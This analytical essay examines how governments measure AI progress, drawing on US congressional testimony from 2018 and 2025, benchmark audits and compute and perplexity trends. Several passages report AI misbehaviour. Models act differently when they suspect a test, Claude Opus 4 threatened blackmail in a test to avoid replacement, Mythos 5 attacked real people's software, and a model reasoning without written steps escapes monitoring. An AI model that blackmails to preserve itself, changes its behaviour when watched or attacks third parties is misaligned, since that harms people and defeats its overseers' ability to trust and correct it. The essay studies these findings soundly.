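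The leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

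That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all the others were fair, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that, so further gains would have been weak evidence of better programming ability.

The second fault raised scores, because models had seen some of the test material in training. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the problem descriptions or the original human repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one problem when given only its identification number. Nobody could say how much the bad tests had lowered scores or how much memorization had raised them.

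The audit required at least 828 separate reviews by experienced engineers. Palmer's worry about hiring is strongest here, because a government can buy computers more easily than it can find enough experts to read test questions.

### Models that suspect a test

Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations test whether it behaves as its developers intend, for instance by checking whether it deceives its user when it has something to gain. The results are useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and a model that recognises it is being tested might not.

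AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

In 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in a test, but it may not have believed this, and a model that does believe it may still behave the same way. Anthropic has a more relevant measure, which looks inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. It found these signs in 43% of transcripts from its own behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic gives little idea of how much the choices changed, or even in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should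 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

Other evidence on the effect is mixed:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, altered the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and less common when they inserted them, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a similar experiment on models whose weights are public, in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers.
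- In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

The robot figures are suggestive, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests, and a model might refuse those whether or not it suspected a test. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model cautious. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the right response might be to refuse. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

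Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during an AISI security test. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions, it frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing in the test is real.

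Testers may also find it harder to notice a model's suspicions in future, because they mostly detect them by reading its written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, that some of the decline has been faster than they anticipated.

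None of this seriously weakens Clark's premise that the data are missing. The gap is larger than he thought, because a score doesn't provide the information people wanted if the benchmark is outdated or the model detects that it is being tested.

Flawed benchmarks weaken the argument that officials who measure AI will make better policy, because it assumes that the measurements are accurate. An official who took a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified at face value would have been misled about what AI could do by a precise, official-looking number. That may be worse than knowing nothing, since people who know they are guessing tend to leave room for error.

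A partial reply is that people who run tests are better placed to find their flaws. OpenAI discovered the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by examining individual failures, which someone reading a league table could not have done. Something similar has happened in government. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. AISI could challenge the developer's explanation because it had its own results. That supports Clark's point about checking witnesses, although it leaves a minister with two expert opinions and no obvious way to choose between them.

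### From knowledge to policy

Officials can also have a sound measurement and fail to act on it. Another part of Clark's testimony contains some evidence against this worry. When researchers exposed biases in AI systems, he wrote, the operators usually made substantive changes. But those operators were responding to criticism of their own systems. A national measure of AI progress is not a criticism of anyone in particular, so there is less reason to expect anyone to respond to it.

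People who measure AI may also have good reasons to stay out of policy. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's trends report, says that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. This probably helps the institute keep the trust of ministers and companies, but somebody else then has to decide what to do.

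The Office of Technology Assessment shows that good work may not protect an agency from closure. Congress created the office by law in 1972, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Clark praised it as "unbiased, bipartisan, science-driven". After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, the new majority cut its funding, and it closed in 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so Foster needed only an appropriation to bring the office back. More than two decades after it closed, he told the June hearing that supporters were getting "closer and closer every year".

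The OTA's closure is more relevant to where in government AI should be measured than to whether government should measure it. The office only advised, and Congress was its only client, so a single budget decision could close it. NIST, Clark's first choice, also maintains measurements and standards that industry depends on, which makes it harder to abolish. But NIST is part of the executive branch, so Congress would rely on whichever administration is in office for its facts.

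In June, McNerney asked whether an agency for AI should report to Congress or to the administration. Brockman replied that no new agency was necessary, which left the question open. That same day, Comstock was introducing a bill to renew NIST's mandate and give it a role in AI. She described that role as supporting the technology's development, and an agency with that job may not be eager to publish results that make AI look bad.

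## How AGI was explained to legislators

OpenAI's two witnesses gave Congress different pictures of where AI was heading. Clark described harms from systems that already existed or soon would, while Brockman described a system that nobody had built and said he could not predict when it would arrive. The difference matters because what an agency should measure depends partly on where people think AI is heading.

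### Clark's case without AGI

In Clark's testimony, the term AGI appeared only in the attached Charter, which states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Clark used the same sentence in his own argument but replaced "AGI" with "powerful artificial intelligence".

He concentrated on four kinds of harm. The first was accidents, because neural networks make mistakes that seem "alien" even to their builders, which could be dangerous where users need firm guarantees. The second was misuse. Drawing on a report that OpenAI had helped write, he warned that criminals might use AI to improve existing hacking techniques or turn cleaning robots into bomb carriers. He also warned about synthetic media, and mentioned an MIT demonstration that mapped President Trump's face onto President Obama's. The fourth harm he discussed was job losses.

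A member of Congress could accept all of this without believing that machines would ever match human abilities in general. This helped Clark's case for a measurement programme, because sceptics about AGI could support it too. But members who heard only Clark had little reason to think of AI as more than a set of increasingly powerful tools. He wrote that progress was likely to accelerate, but didn't say what it would lead to.

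### Brockman's case for taking AGI seriously

Brockman defined AGI in the third sentence of his written testimony as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. He added that AGI might also help with lawmaking or running countries. In his spoken statement he mentioned only international disputes and city planning.

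People usually distinguish narrow from general AI by the number of tasks a system can do. Brockman thought the difficulty of the tasks mattered as well. OpenAI had found that it had to build more general systems to solve harder problems, because solving them meant letting the machine learn more for itself instead of having people supply the knowledge. If that is right, researchers who only want a better translator or game player are also moving towards AGI.

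Brockman based his claim that AGI might come "sooner than commonly expected" on the three things he said every AI system needs: algorithms, data and compute. He argued that data was becoming less of an obstacle. One of OpenAI's recent networks had learned from the unlabelled text of 7,000 books, and a simulated robot could generate as much training data as the available computers allowed. Compute was growing very quickly. Brockman admitted that he did not know whether modest improvements in algorithms would be enough or whether the field would have to wait for a breakthrough.

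The claim is weaker than it sounds. Brockman didn't say what the common expectation was or give a date of his own, so almost nothing that happened later could have proved him wrong. But it was strong enough to justify spending a little money to find out whether a change this large was coming, since even a modest chance would make that worthwhile.

### Rapid change as the core danger

Brockman thought the core danger of AGI was the speed of the change it could cause. Society might end up somewhere undesirable before anyone noticed where it was going. He expected the world to change more with AGI than it had since the 1500s.

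In his spoken statement, as transcribed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he named three ways this could go wrong:

- Machines might pursue goals that their operators had specified badly.
- Malicious people might take over systems already in use.
- The economy might grow out of control "for its own sake", without improving people's lives.

Clark had made the first two points in April, with his example of a robot that dragged a table and his warnings about misuse. Brockman's point about a runaway economy was new, and he did not explain how it would happen. When Marc Veasey of Texas asked how seriously to take the "doomsday" scenarios, Brockman again mentioned unsafe technology and malicious people, but instead of the economy he raised the question of who would own AGI and what values it would have. He probably had the same worry in mind both times, since he had asked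 in writing whether everyone would remain a "meaningful" actor in society, or only those who owned a share in the technology.

He also told Veasey that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. A description of Uber would have baffled someone from that time, and the internet's builders left out security, which people then spent some 30 years trying to add. He said a similar story might take much less time with AGI. The comparison is a good argument for working on safety early, but it also shows why that is hard, since a legislator in 1958 would have had very little idea what to prepare for.

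Brockman's most specific warning about governments concerned a military arms race, which he wrote would pressure countries to deploy an AGI before properly checking that it was safe. Yet he told Weber that he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline to this technology". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant that governments could affect how hastily someone deploys AGI but not when it becomes possible to build.

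He advised other well-known figures in the field against both panic and a lack of caution. They had tried to calm people by saying AGI was nothing to worry about or unimaginably far away, and he thought they were as overconfident as the people who were panicking.

### The Charter's promise to stand aside

OpenAI addressed the danger of a race in its Charter. In the section on long-term safety, it wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development might become a competition "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

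This is an unusual promise for an organisation to make. It is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and cared enough about safety. The promise covers only a project that is ahead of OpenAI, so it would not require OpenAI to slow down if it were in the lead or level with a rival.

The trigger also depends on a two-year forecast of AGI, so without better forecasts OpenAI could not have known when its promise applied. Brockman told members that nobody could yet confidently predict when AGI would arrive, which is why he wanted governments to measure progress.

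In his written testimony, Brockman said that three of the Charter's four sections captured OpenAI's views on safe and responsible development. He left out "Technical Leadership", which commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge. There is a reasonable case for that commitment, because a laboratory that has fallen behind may have little influence on how others build AGI. But every laboratory that reasons this way adds another competitor to the race. Members of Congress who relied on Brockman's summary would have missed this part of OpenAI's plan.

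### The disagreement over timing

At the June hearing, before any witness had spoken, Comstock stated as settled fact that AGI was decades away. Persons soon gave a similar estimate. In April, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Hurd had asked Lyons, but not Clark, what the next technical milestone for AI was and whether it was nine months or twenty years off. Lyons also guessed decades, but warned that the other witnesses might disagree.

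These estimates are less comparable than they look, because each speaker was describing something different:

| Speaker | What they were dating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lyons | AI that can be applied to more general tasks than the narrow systems of 2018 | "probably decades" |
| Comstock | Machines with human intelligence | Decades |
| Persons | Intelligence on a par with people's, or beyond it | Unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all" |
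| Brockman | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | No date, but perhaps sooner than expected |

When Lipinski raised the conflict between Brockman and the GAO, he asked whether the GAO had missed something, then invited Persons to respond.

Brockman explained his own reasoning instead of discussing the GAO's report. He said that too much of the debate rested on emotion or intuition. He also said that the kinds of data researchers could use were changing rapidly and that compute was growing far faster than in earlier decades. He did not conclude that AGI would come soon, but he said that for the next five years "we're in a fog" and nobody could rule it out. He compared AGI's possible effects to those of the agricultural revolution.

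Persons agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were improving together, but said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how quickly general AI might arrive. He said the problems were extremely complex, and that it was hard to imitate human intelligence when nobody had properly defined or understood it. He added that the GAO's experts expected AI to help people do things better rather than replace them. Lipinski, short of time, then interrupted to ask about jobs.

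Brockman based his argument on the growth in inputs to AI systems, while Persons emphasized how hard the intended results would be to achieve. Both could be right, because inputs can grow enormously and still be insufficient to produce those results.

Persons's best objection weakens Brockman's case less than it first seems to, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require a machine to imitate human intelligence or anyone to say what intelligence is. A system would count as AGI if it did the work better than people do, by whatever method. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the term meant, and Lipinski's five minutes were too short to separate this from the disagreement about the future.

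Li gave no date. She called AI a "nascent" science, perhaps still in its "pre-Newtonian" days, which suggests her view was closer to Persons's. When Esty asked about diversity, Li said her own doomsday scenario would be to wake up in twenty years and find a lack of diversity among the people who build and lead the technology. She gave the example of face-recognition systems that work best on white men. Unlike Brockman's worry, hers concerned systems already in use and would be just as serious if AGI never arrived.

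### Which work, how much of it, and who decides

Weber was the only member to question OpenAI's definition. He first misread it to mean that OpenAI's mission was to make AI better for the most economically valuable work. After Brockman corrected him, Weber read the sentence aloud and asked what "most economically valuable work" meant.

When spoken, the phrase can mean either the majority of economically valuable work or the work that has the most value. The written sentence supports the first reading, but Brockman's answer partly suggested the second, because his examples included starting companies and "very high intellectual work". He also mentioned cleaning up disaster sites and conceded that the field had not entirely agreed on a definition. Weber then moved on to job training.

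Cleaning up a disaster site is physical work, and including such work makes the test much harder. An AI system confined to a computer could write books and negotiate deals but not clear rubble, so if physical work counts, AGI also needs very capable robots. Unpaid work is another difficulty. Looking after one's own child is obviously valuable but unpaid, while a nursery worker is paid to do much the same.

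"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and the choice can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 70 earn $30,000 a year and 30 earn $100,000. An AI system outperforms all 30 of the better-paid workers and none of the others. Those workers hold 30% of the jobs but earn 59% of the wages ($3 million of $5.1 million), so the system is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs.

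The result can also change without any change in the system. If competition from AI halves the pay for those 30 jobs, their share of wages falls to 42%, and the system no longer qualifies. Anyone using the definition as a test would have to base it on wages from a fixed year.

Counting the tasks an AI system does better than people doesn't show whether it can do a job. A system could be better than the intensive-care nurse in Li's example at most tasks and still be unable to replace the nurse, because someone has to do the rest and decide which task comes next. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition presumably rules out such a system, but OpenAI didn't say how long a system must work without help, or whether it must beat an average worker or an excellent one.

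OpenAI also did not say who would judge whether AGI had been reached. In 2018 the obvious candidate was OpenAI itself, which had tied its mission and its promise to stand aside to this milestone. An outside body with labour statistics would be more credible, but it would first have to settle all these questions.

Despite these problems, the definition has the advantage of referring to things people can observe, and most of the ambiguity would disappear if someone specified the kinds of work, the year and the human comparison. It is much less useful as a warning threshold, because an AI system that was excellent at hacking and useless at everything else would fall far short of AGI and could still do great harm. Brockman seemed to recognise that the threshold had no special importance, since he ended his written testimony by calling the post-AGI world "more of an arbitrary marker" than a destination.

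### Clark and the race with China, June 2025

Clark, by then representing Anthropic, testified to the House on 25 June 2025 at a hearing whose official subject was the race that Brockman had warned about. *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), the announcement from the House Select Committee on China, described the hearing as about the "AI Arms Race". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, had been present when Clark testified in April 2018.

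Clark's two main points in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) were that the United States could win the race to build "powerful AI", and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He had told Semafor the same thing before testifying (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025).

Clark again avoided the term AGI, both in writing and aloud. He now used "powerful AI" to mean a major advance on current systems, something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He believed it might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027, but gave no argument for those dates. Brockman had given Congress an argument but no date. No member asked Clark to justify his dates, although another witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, had just told them that predicting how the competition over AI would develop was difficult, if not impossible.

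The biggest change was in how Clark spoke about other countries. In 2018 he had wanted America to lead, but mainly in setting norms that would benefit "the entire world". Brockman had written that year that any society that built safe AGI would "win collectively". Now Clark argued that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its developers wanted, and that America must prevail. He also asked for stronger export controls on advanced chips.

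Clark supported his warnings about Chinese AI with Anthropic's own tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic judged R1 to be about six months behind the best American models in abilities relevant to national security. An updated version of R1 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. Anthropic's latest Claude models refused 12 and 13, and so still answered about half.

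Clark's main example of an accident involved Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4. Testers gave it the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". His evidence doesn't really support this, because American laboratories had not eliminated the behaviour either.

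In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Neal Dunn of Florida asks Clark whether he should be worried. Clark says he shouldn't, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn replies that he isn't sure he feels "a lot better", which is reasonable, since publishing a fault doesn't fix it.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi praised much of what Clark said but complained that he kept reassuring members and left out the larger risks. That seems fair about his answer to Dunn. Thezvi also charged that Anthropic hides how bad things are, which is harder to accept without evidence, especially since the most alarming result discussed at the hearing came from Anthropic's own published research.

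Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked Clark how far getting safety right might slow America down, a worry Brockman had expressed earlier. Clark replied that he saw no trade-off so far, and that safety would help to sell American AI just as seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. When Mahnken was asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, he answered "Absolutely". Later, when Ro Khanna of California suggested compulsory outside checks for some high-risk uses of AI, Clark himself spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

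The car comparison works for faults that customers notice, since a business will pay more for a model that doesn't invent figures. Clark told Dunn that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for hidden "sleeper" behaviour, which appears only in response to a particular trigger. A business has less reason to pay for those tests, and a month's delay matters in a close race.

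Ritchie Torres of New York called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Clark said the comparison was partly wrong, because private companies had created modern AI, but he agreed that the energy and computing power should be in the United States. He now used the race to argue for safety as well, telling Nathaniel Moran of Texas that nobody would want a system designing its own successor if it occasionally attempts blackmail, and that America had to solve such problems "or else, you will lose the race".

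Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, sounded most like Brockman had in 2018. He told members that there were two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and one of "humanity against time", to prepare for superintelligence before people lost control of it. If such systems appeared imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing about reducing the risks. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted an international agreement resembling the Geneva Conventions, and asked which norms for military AI should be non-negotiable. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, began his reply with Anthropic's commitment to systems that are "reliable, interpretable, and steerable", which is a company's aim rather than a rule that countries could agree on.

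### The expectations of 2018 by late 2026

Brockman's claim that harder problems lead to more general systems has held up best. The Claude models that Clark described in 2025 could act as an office assistant, write code, find security flaws and answer questions about biology. Lyons had expected roughly this milestone to take decades, but it took a few years.

Persons's forecast is harder to judge because he set a higher bar and only eight years have passed. Progress has been very uneven. In 2025, Clark reported that Claude and R1 outperformed human experts on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons. But when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to speed up the training of another AI model, it achieved a 200% improvement, compared with 400% for an experienced engineer. Models have improved greatly since then, as GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics show.

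Whether AGI has now arrived by OpenAI's definition depends on the questions Weber raised. It has not if physical work counts, because robots still cannot take over most of what nurses and builders do, but the case is much closer if only work at a computer counts. Either way, it was a mistake in 2018 to treat "decades" as settled. Clark's predicted date for powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, is still a few months away, but a "country of geniuses" is even harder to test for than AGI.

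The warning about badly specified goals has also gained support. The evidence in 2018 was a robot that moved a table, and by 2026 it included Claude Mythos 5's attempts to attack real people's software. Statements by members of both parties in 2025 suggest that Brockman was also right about the adversarial climate. It is less clear that the race has made anyone deploy a dangerous system too early, which was the harm he predicted.

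The Charter's promise to stand aside has done little to prevent competition. Clark, who had presented the Charter to Congress for OpenAI, later moved to its rival Anthropic. In June 2025 he told the House that powerful AI might be less than two years away and that Anthropic's goal was to "win the race".

In 2018, Clark told Kelly that he could not predict how many jobs a new industrial robot would destroy, and nobody has yet properly answered the question of how AI will affect jobs. When Khanna asked him in 2025 what to do about graduates who could not find work, Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. Asked if he had any other ideas, he replied, "I think that we have to start with data." Data on robots has improved somewhat. Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the Census Bureau now asks manufacturers in its annual survey how many robot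 arms they buy.

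## The compute figure shown to Congress

OpenAI's two witnesses asked for a great deal of data and presented one completed OpenAI study. Published on 16 May 2018, between the two hearings, it examined how much calculation, or compute, had gone into training well-known AI systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. In June, Brockman used this finding as his main evidence that AGI might arrive early. The study's first author was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and the revised version, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), lists Clark in its acknowledgements.

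### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI tried to count every addition and multiplication a computer performed while training one system. It measured these in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI counted the operations in a single training run, rather than measuring chip speed or data centre size, because it thought this was the best guide to how powerful the leading models were.

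It worked out the totals mostly from published papers, in two ways. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever and his colleagues trained in 2012, shows both:

- **Counting operations.** AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps on each image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much work as just processing it. The training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. OpenAI's total was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.
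- **Timing the hardware.** Training took between five and six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of that speed in practice, which gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

Those two answers are very close, but some of the other estimates involved more guesswork. For the production version of a translation system, OpenAI started with the known training time of a research version. It estimated that the production version had needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute, so it multiplied by about 32.

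OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly affect the doubling time. If the estimates for the first and last systems were both wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the true rise could be as small as 33,000-fold or as large as 2.7 million-fold, but the doubling time would still be between about 3 and 4.3 months.

The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI chose the chart's 15 systems because they were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail. The chart therefore shows how much compute the most ambitious projects used, not how much a typical one did. The 300,000-fold figure compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, which must have used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. The translation system used 79, about 14,000 times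 as much as AlexNet. Comparing AlexNet with that system instead would still have shown Congress a remarkable rise, but a much smaller one.

### Checking Brockman's arithmetic

A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings. At 3.5 months each, they would take about five years and four months. In his written testimony, Brockman said the doubling had gone on "for the past six years". He compared it with Moore's Law, the tendency of computer chips to double in capacity at regular intervals. He wrote that doubling every 18 months would have produced a 12-fold rise over the same period.

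That is right for 64 months. Over a full six years, Moore's Law would give a 16-fold increase, and a 3.5-month doubling would give an increase of about 1.6 million-fold. So Brockman had rounded the period up to six years, and his other figures are consistent with each other.

In his spoken testimony, he compared the growth to a phone battery whose life increases from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years after another five years, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The arithmetic is also correct. Three hundred thousand days is 821 years, and another five years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies that by about 145,000, which makes 119 million years.

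The battery comparison is misleading about the cause, though. It suggests that the technology itself had become 300,000 times better, but OpenAI's own explanation was that researchers had mainly found ways to use more chips at once and had been willing to pay for them. If chips had improved only at the pace of Moore's Law, they would account for a 12-fold rise, and other causes would have to explain the remaining factor of 25,000. Brockman told Congress about the faster computers and about using many of them together, but not about the willingness to pay.

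OpenAI's revised study gives slightly different numbers, with a doubling time of 3.4 months for compute and two years for Moore's Law. OpenAI says a two-year doubling period would have produced only a 7-fold rise. The comparison looks more dramatic than the one Congress heard, mostly because the revised study uses a slower version of Moore's Law.

OpenAI also extended the record back to 1959, using rougher estimates. Until 2012, compute in notable systems had doubled about every two years. This is probably the study's most useful finding for a legislator, because it showed that the growth rate had changed.

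### What the figure could not show

OpenAI said it measured compute because compute is "unusually quantifiable", while new algorithms and data are hard to track. It added that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, but the study didn't measure performance or estimate how much compute AGI would need.

An appendix lists recent results that needed very little compute. One of them, *Attention Is All You Need* (June 2017), used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. OpenAI was correct that such results did not affect its calculation. But an official who relied on the compute chart in 2018 would have focused on board games and missed the Transformer, which was the more important invention.

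### How the five-year projection fared

Brockman made a stronger projection in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony. In writing, he expected "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years", and said OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups, most of them American. In his spoken testimony, he said OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for five years on proven hardware. OpenAI was more cautious in the study, where it said the trend could last "several more years" and warned that cost would eventually limit it.

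OpenAI's own numbers implied a cost problem. OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million. An 18-month doubling would make chips about ten times better value over the five years. Even so, starting from $5 million, a run with 145,000 times the compute would need more than $70 billion of hardware. This was not impossible, since OpenAI put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year, but one buyer would have had to spend a very large share of it.

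The stronger projection failed. AlphaGo Zero's training took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, so five more years of growth at the same pace would have brought the largest training runs to about 2 × 10²⁸ by 2023. Suleyman's *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) puts the largest models of 2025 at just over 10²⁶, which is roughly a hundredth of the projected level, two years after the deadline. The weaker, written version held up because compute kept growing substantially.

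Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes the same history as a trillion-fold rise since 2010, which sounds as though the trend had barely slowed. The difference comes from the starting point:

| Starting point | Operations | Rise to 10²⁶ in 2025 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deep learning models, 2010 | 10¹⁴ | 1 trillion-fold | 4.5 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 200 million-fold | 5.7 months |
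| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 670-fold | 10 months |

AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of compute for its time, so growth looks fast if the measurement ends there and slow if it starts there. The middle row is probably the fairest summary of the whole period, but only the last row tests Brockman's prediction.

Recent growth rates are also well below the tenfold annual growth of 2012 to 2017. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while compute capacity, estimated from chip sales, grew 2.6-fold in a year. These are totals for companies and for the industry, so they don't measure the size of any single training run.

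The compute used in a single training run may no longer be a good measure of progress at the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less, and that these included models that advanced the state of the art (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). In 2018 OpenAI could work out a rival's compute from its published papers, but outsiders now have to guess, and McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the figure. A government that had kept OpenAI's chart up to date would have seen little or no growth in compute at Anthropic in a year when its models improved greatly.

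### Perplexity, the new candidate

OpenAI has since proposed a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist argues that perplexity is the best way to follow progress because most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

A language model reads a text one word at a time and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose a model gave the four words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that we can convert each probability p into a "surprisal" of −log₂ p, measured in bits. The surprisals here are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits. Perplexity is 2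 raised to the power of that average, so here it is 4. This means the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers usually report the average surprisal itself, which they call log-perplexity or loss, and lower values are better. When they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text, they call it pretraining loss.

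On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Below 0.8, models showed transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking, and at around 0.76 they began producing a stream of new mathematical results.

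Pachocki expects another jump between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what it will consist of. The compute figure had the same limitation. Perplexity is a better guide than compute to what a model has learned, but people still find out which abilities go with which score only after building the model.

METR's analysis suggests the next jump could come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

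A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once in the spring, when a backlog of research produced results. This fits the record quite well. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If gw is right, the slow period was the unusual one and the recent pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the bend in the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

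Other measures put the acceleration at a different time. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, starts to rise 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. The index also shows no break to match the one in 2026. METR has hypothesized that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

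### The dispute over limits

Pachocki wanted to use perplexity not only for forecasting but also, with other measurements, to set "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Brockman, who in 2018 had wanted measurement so that policymakers could see AGI coming, now wanted it to help decide when developers should stop.

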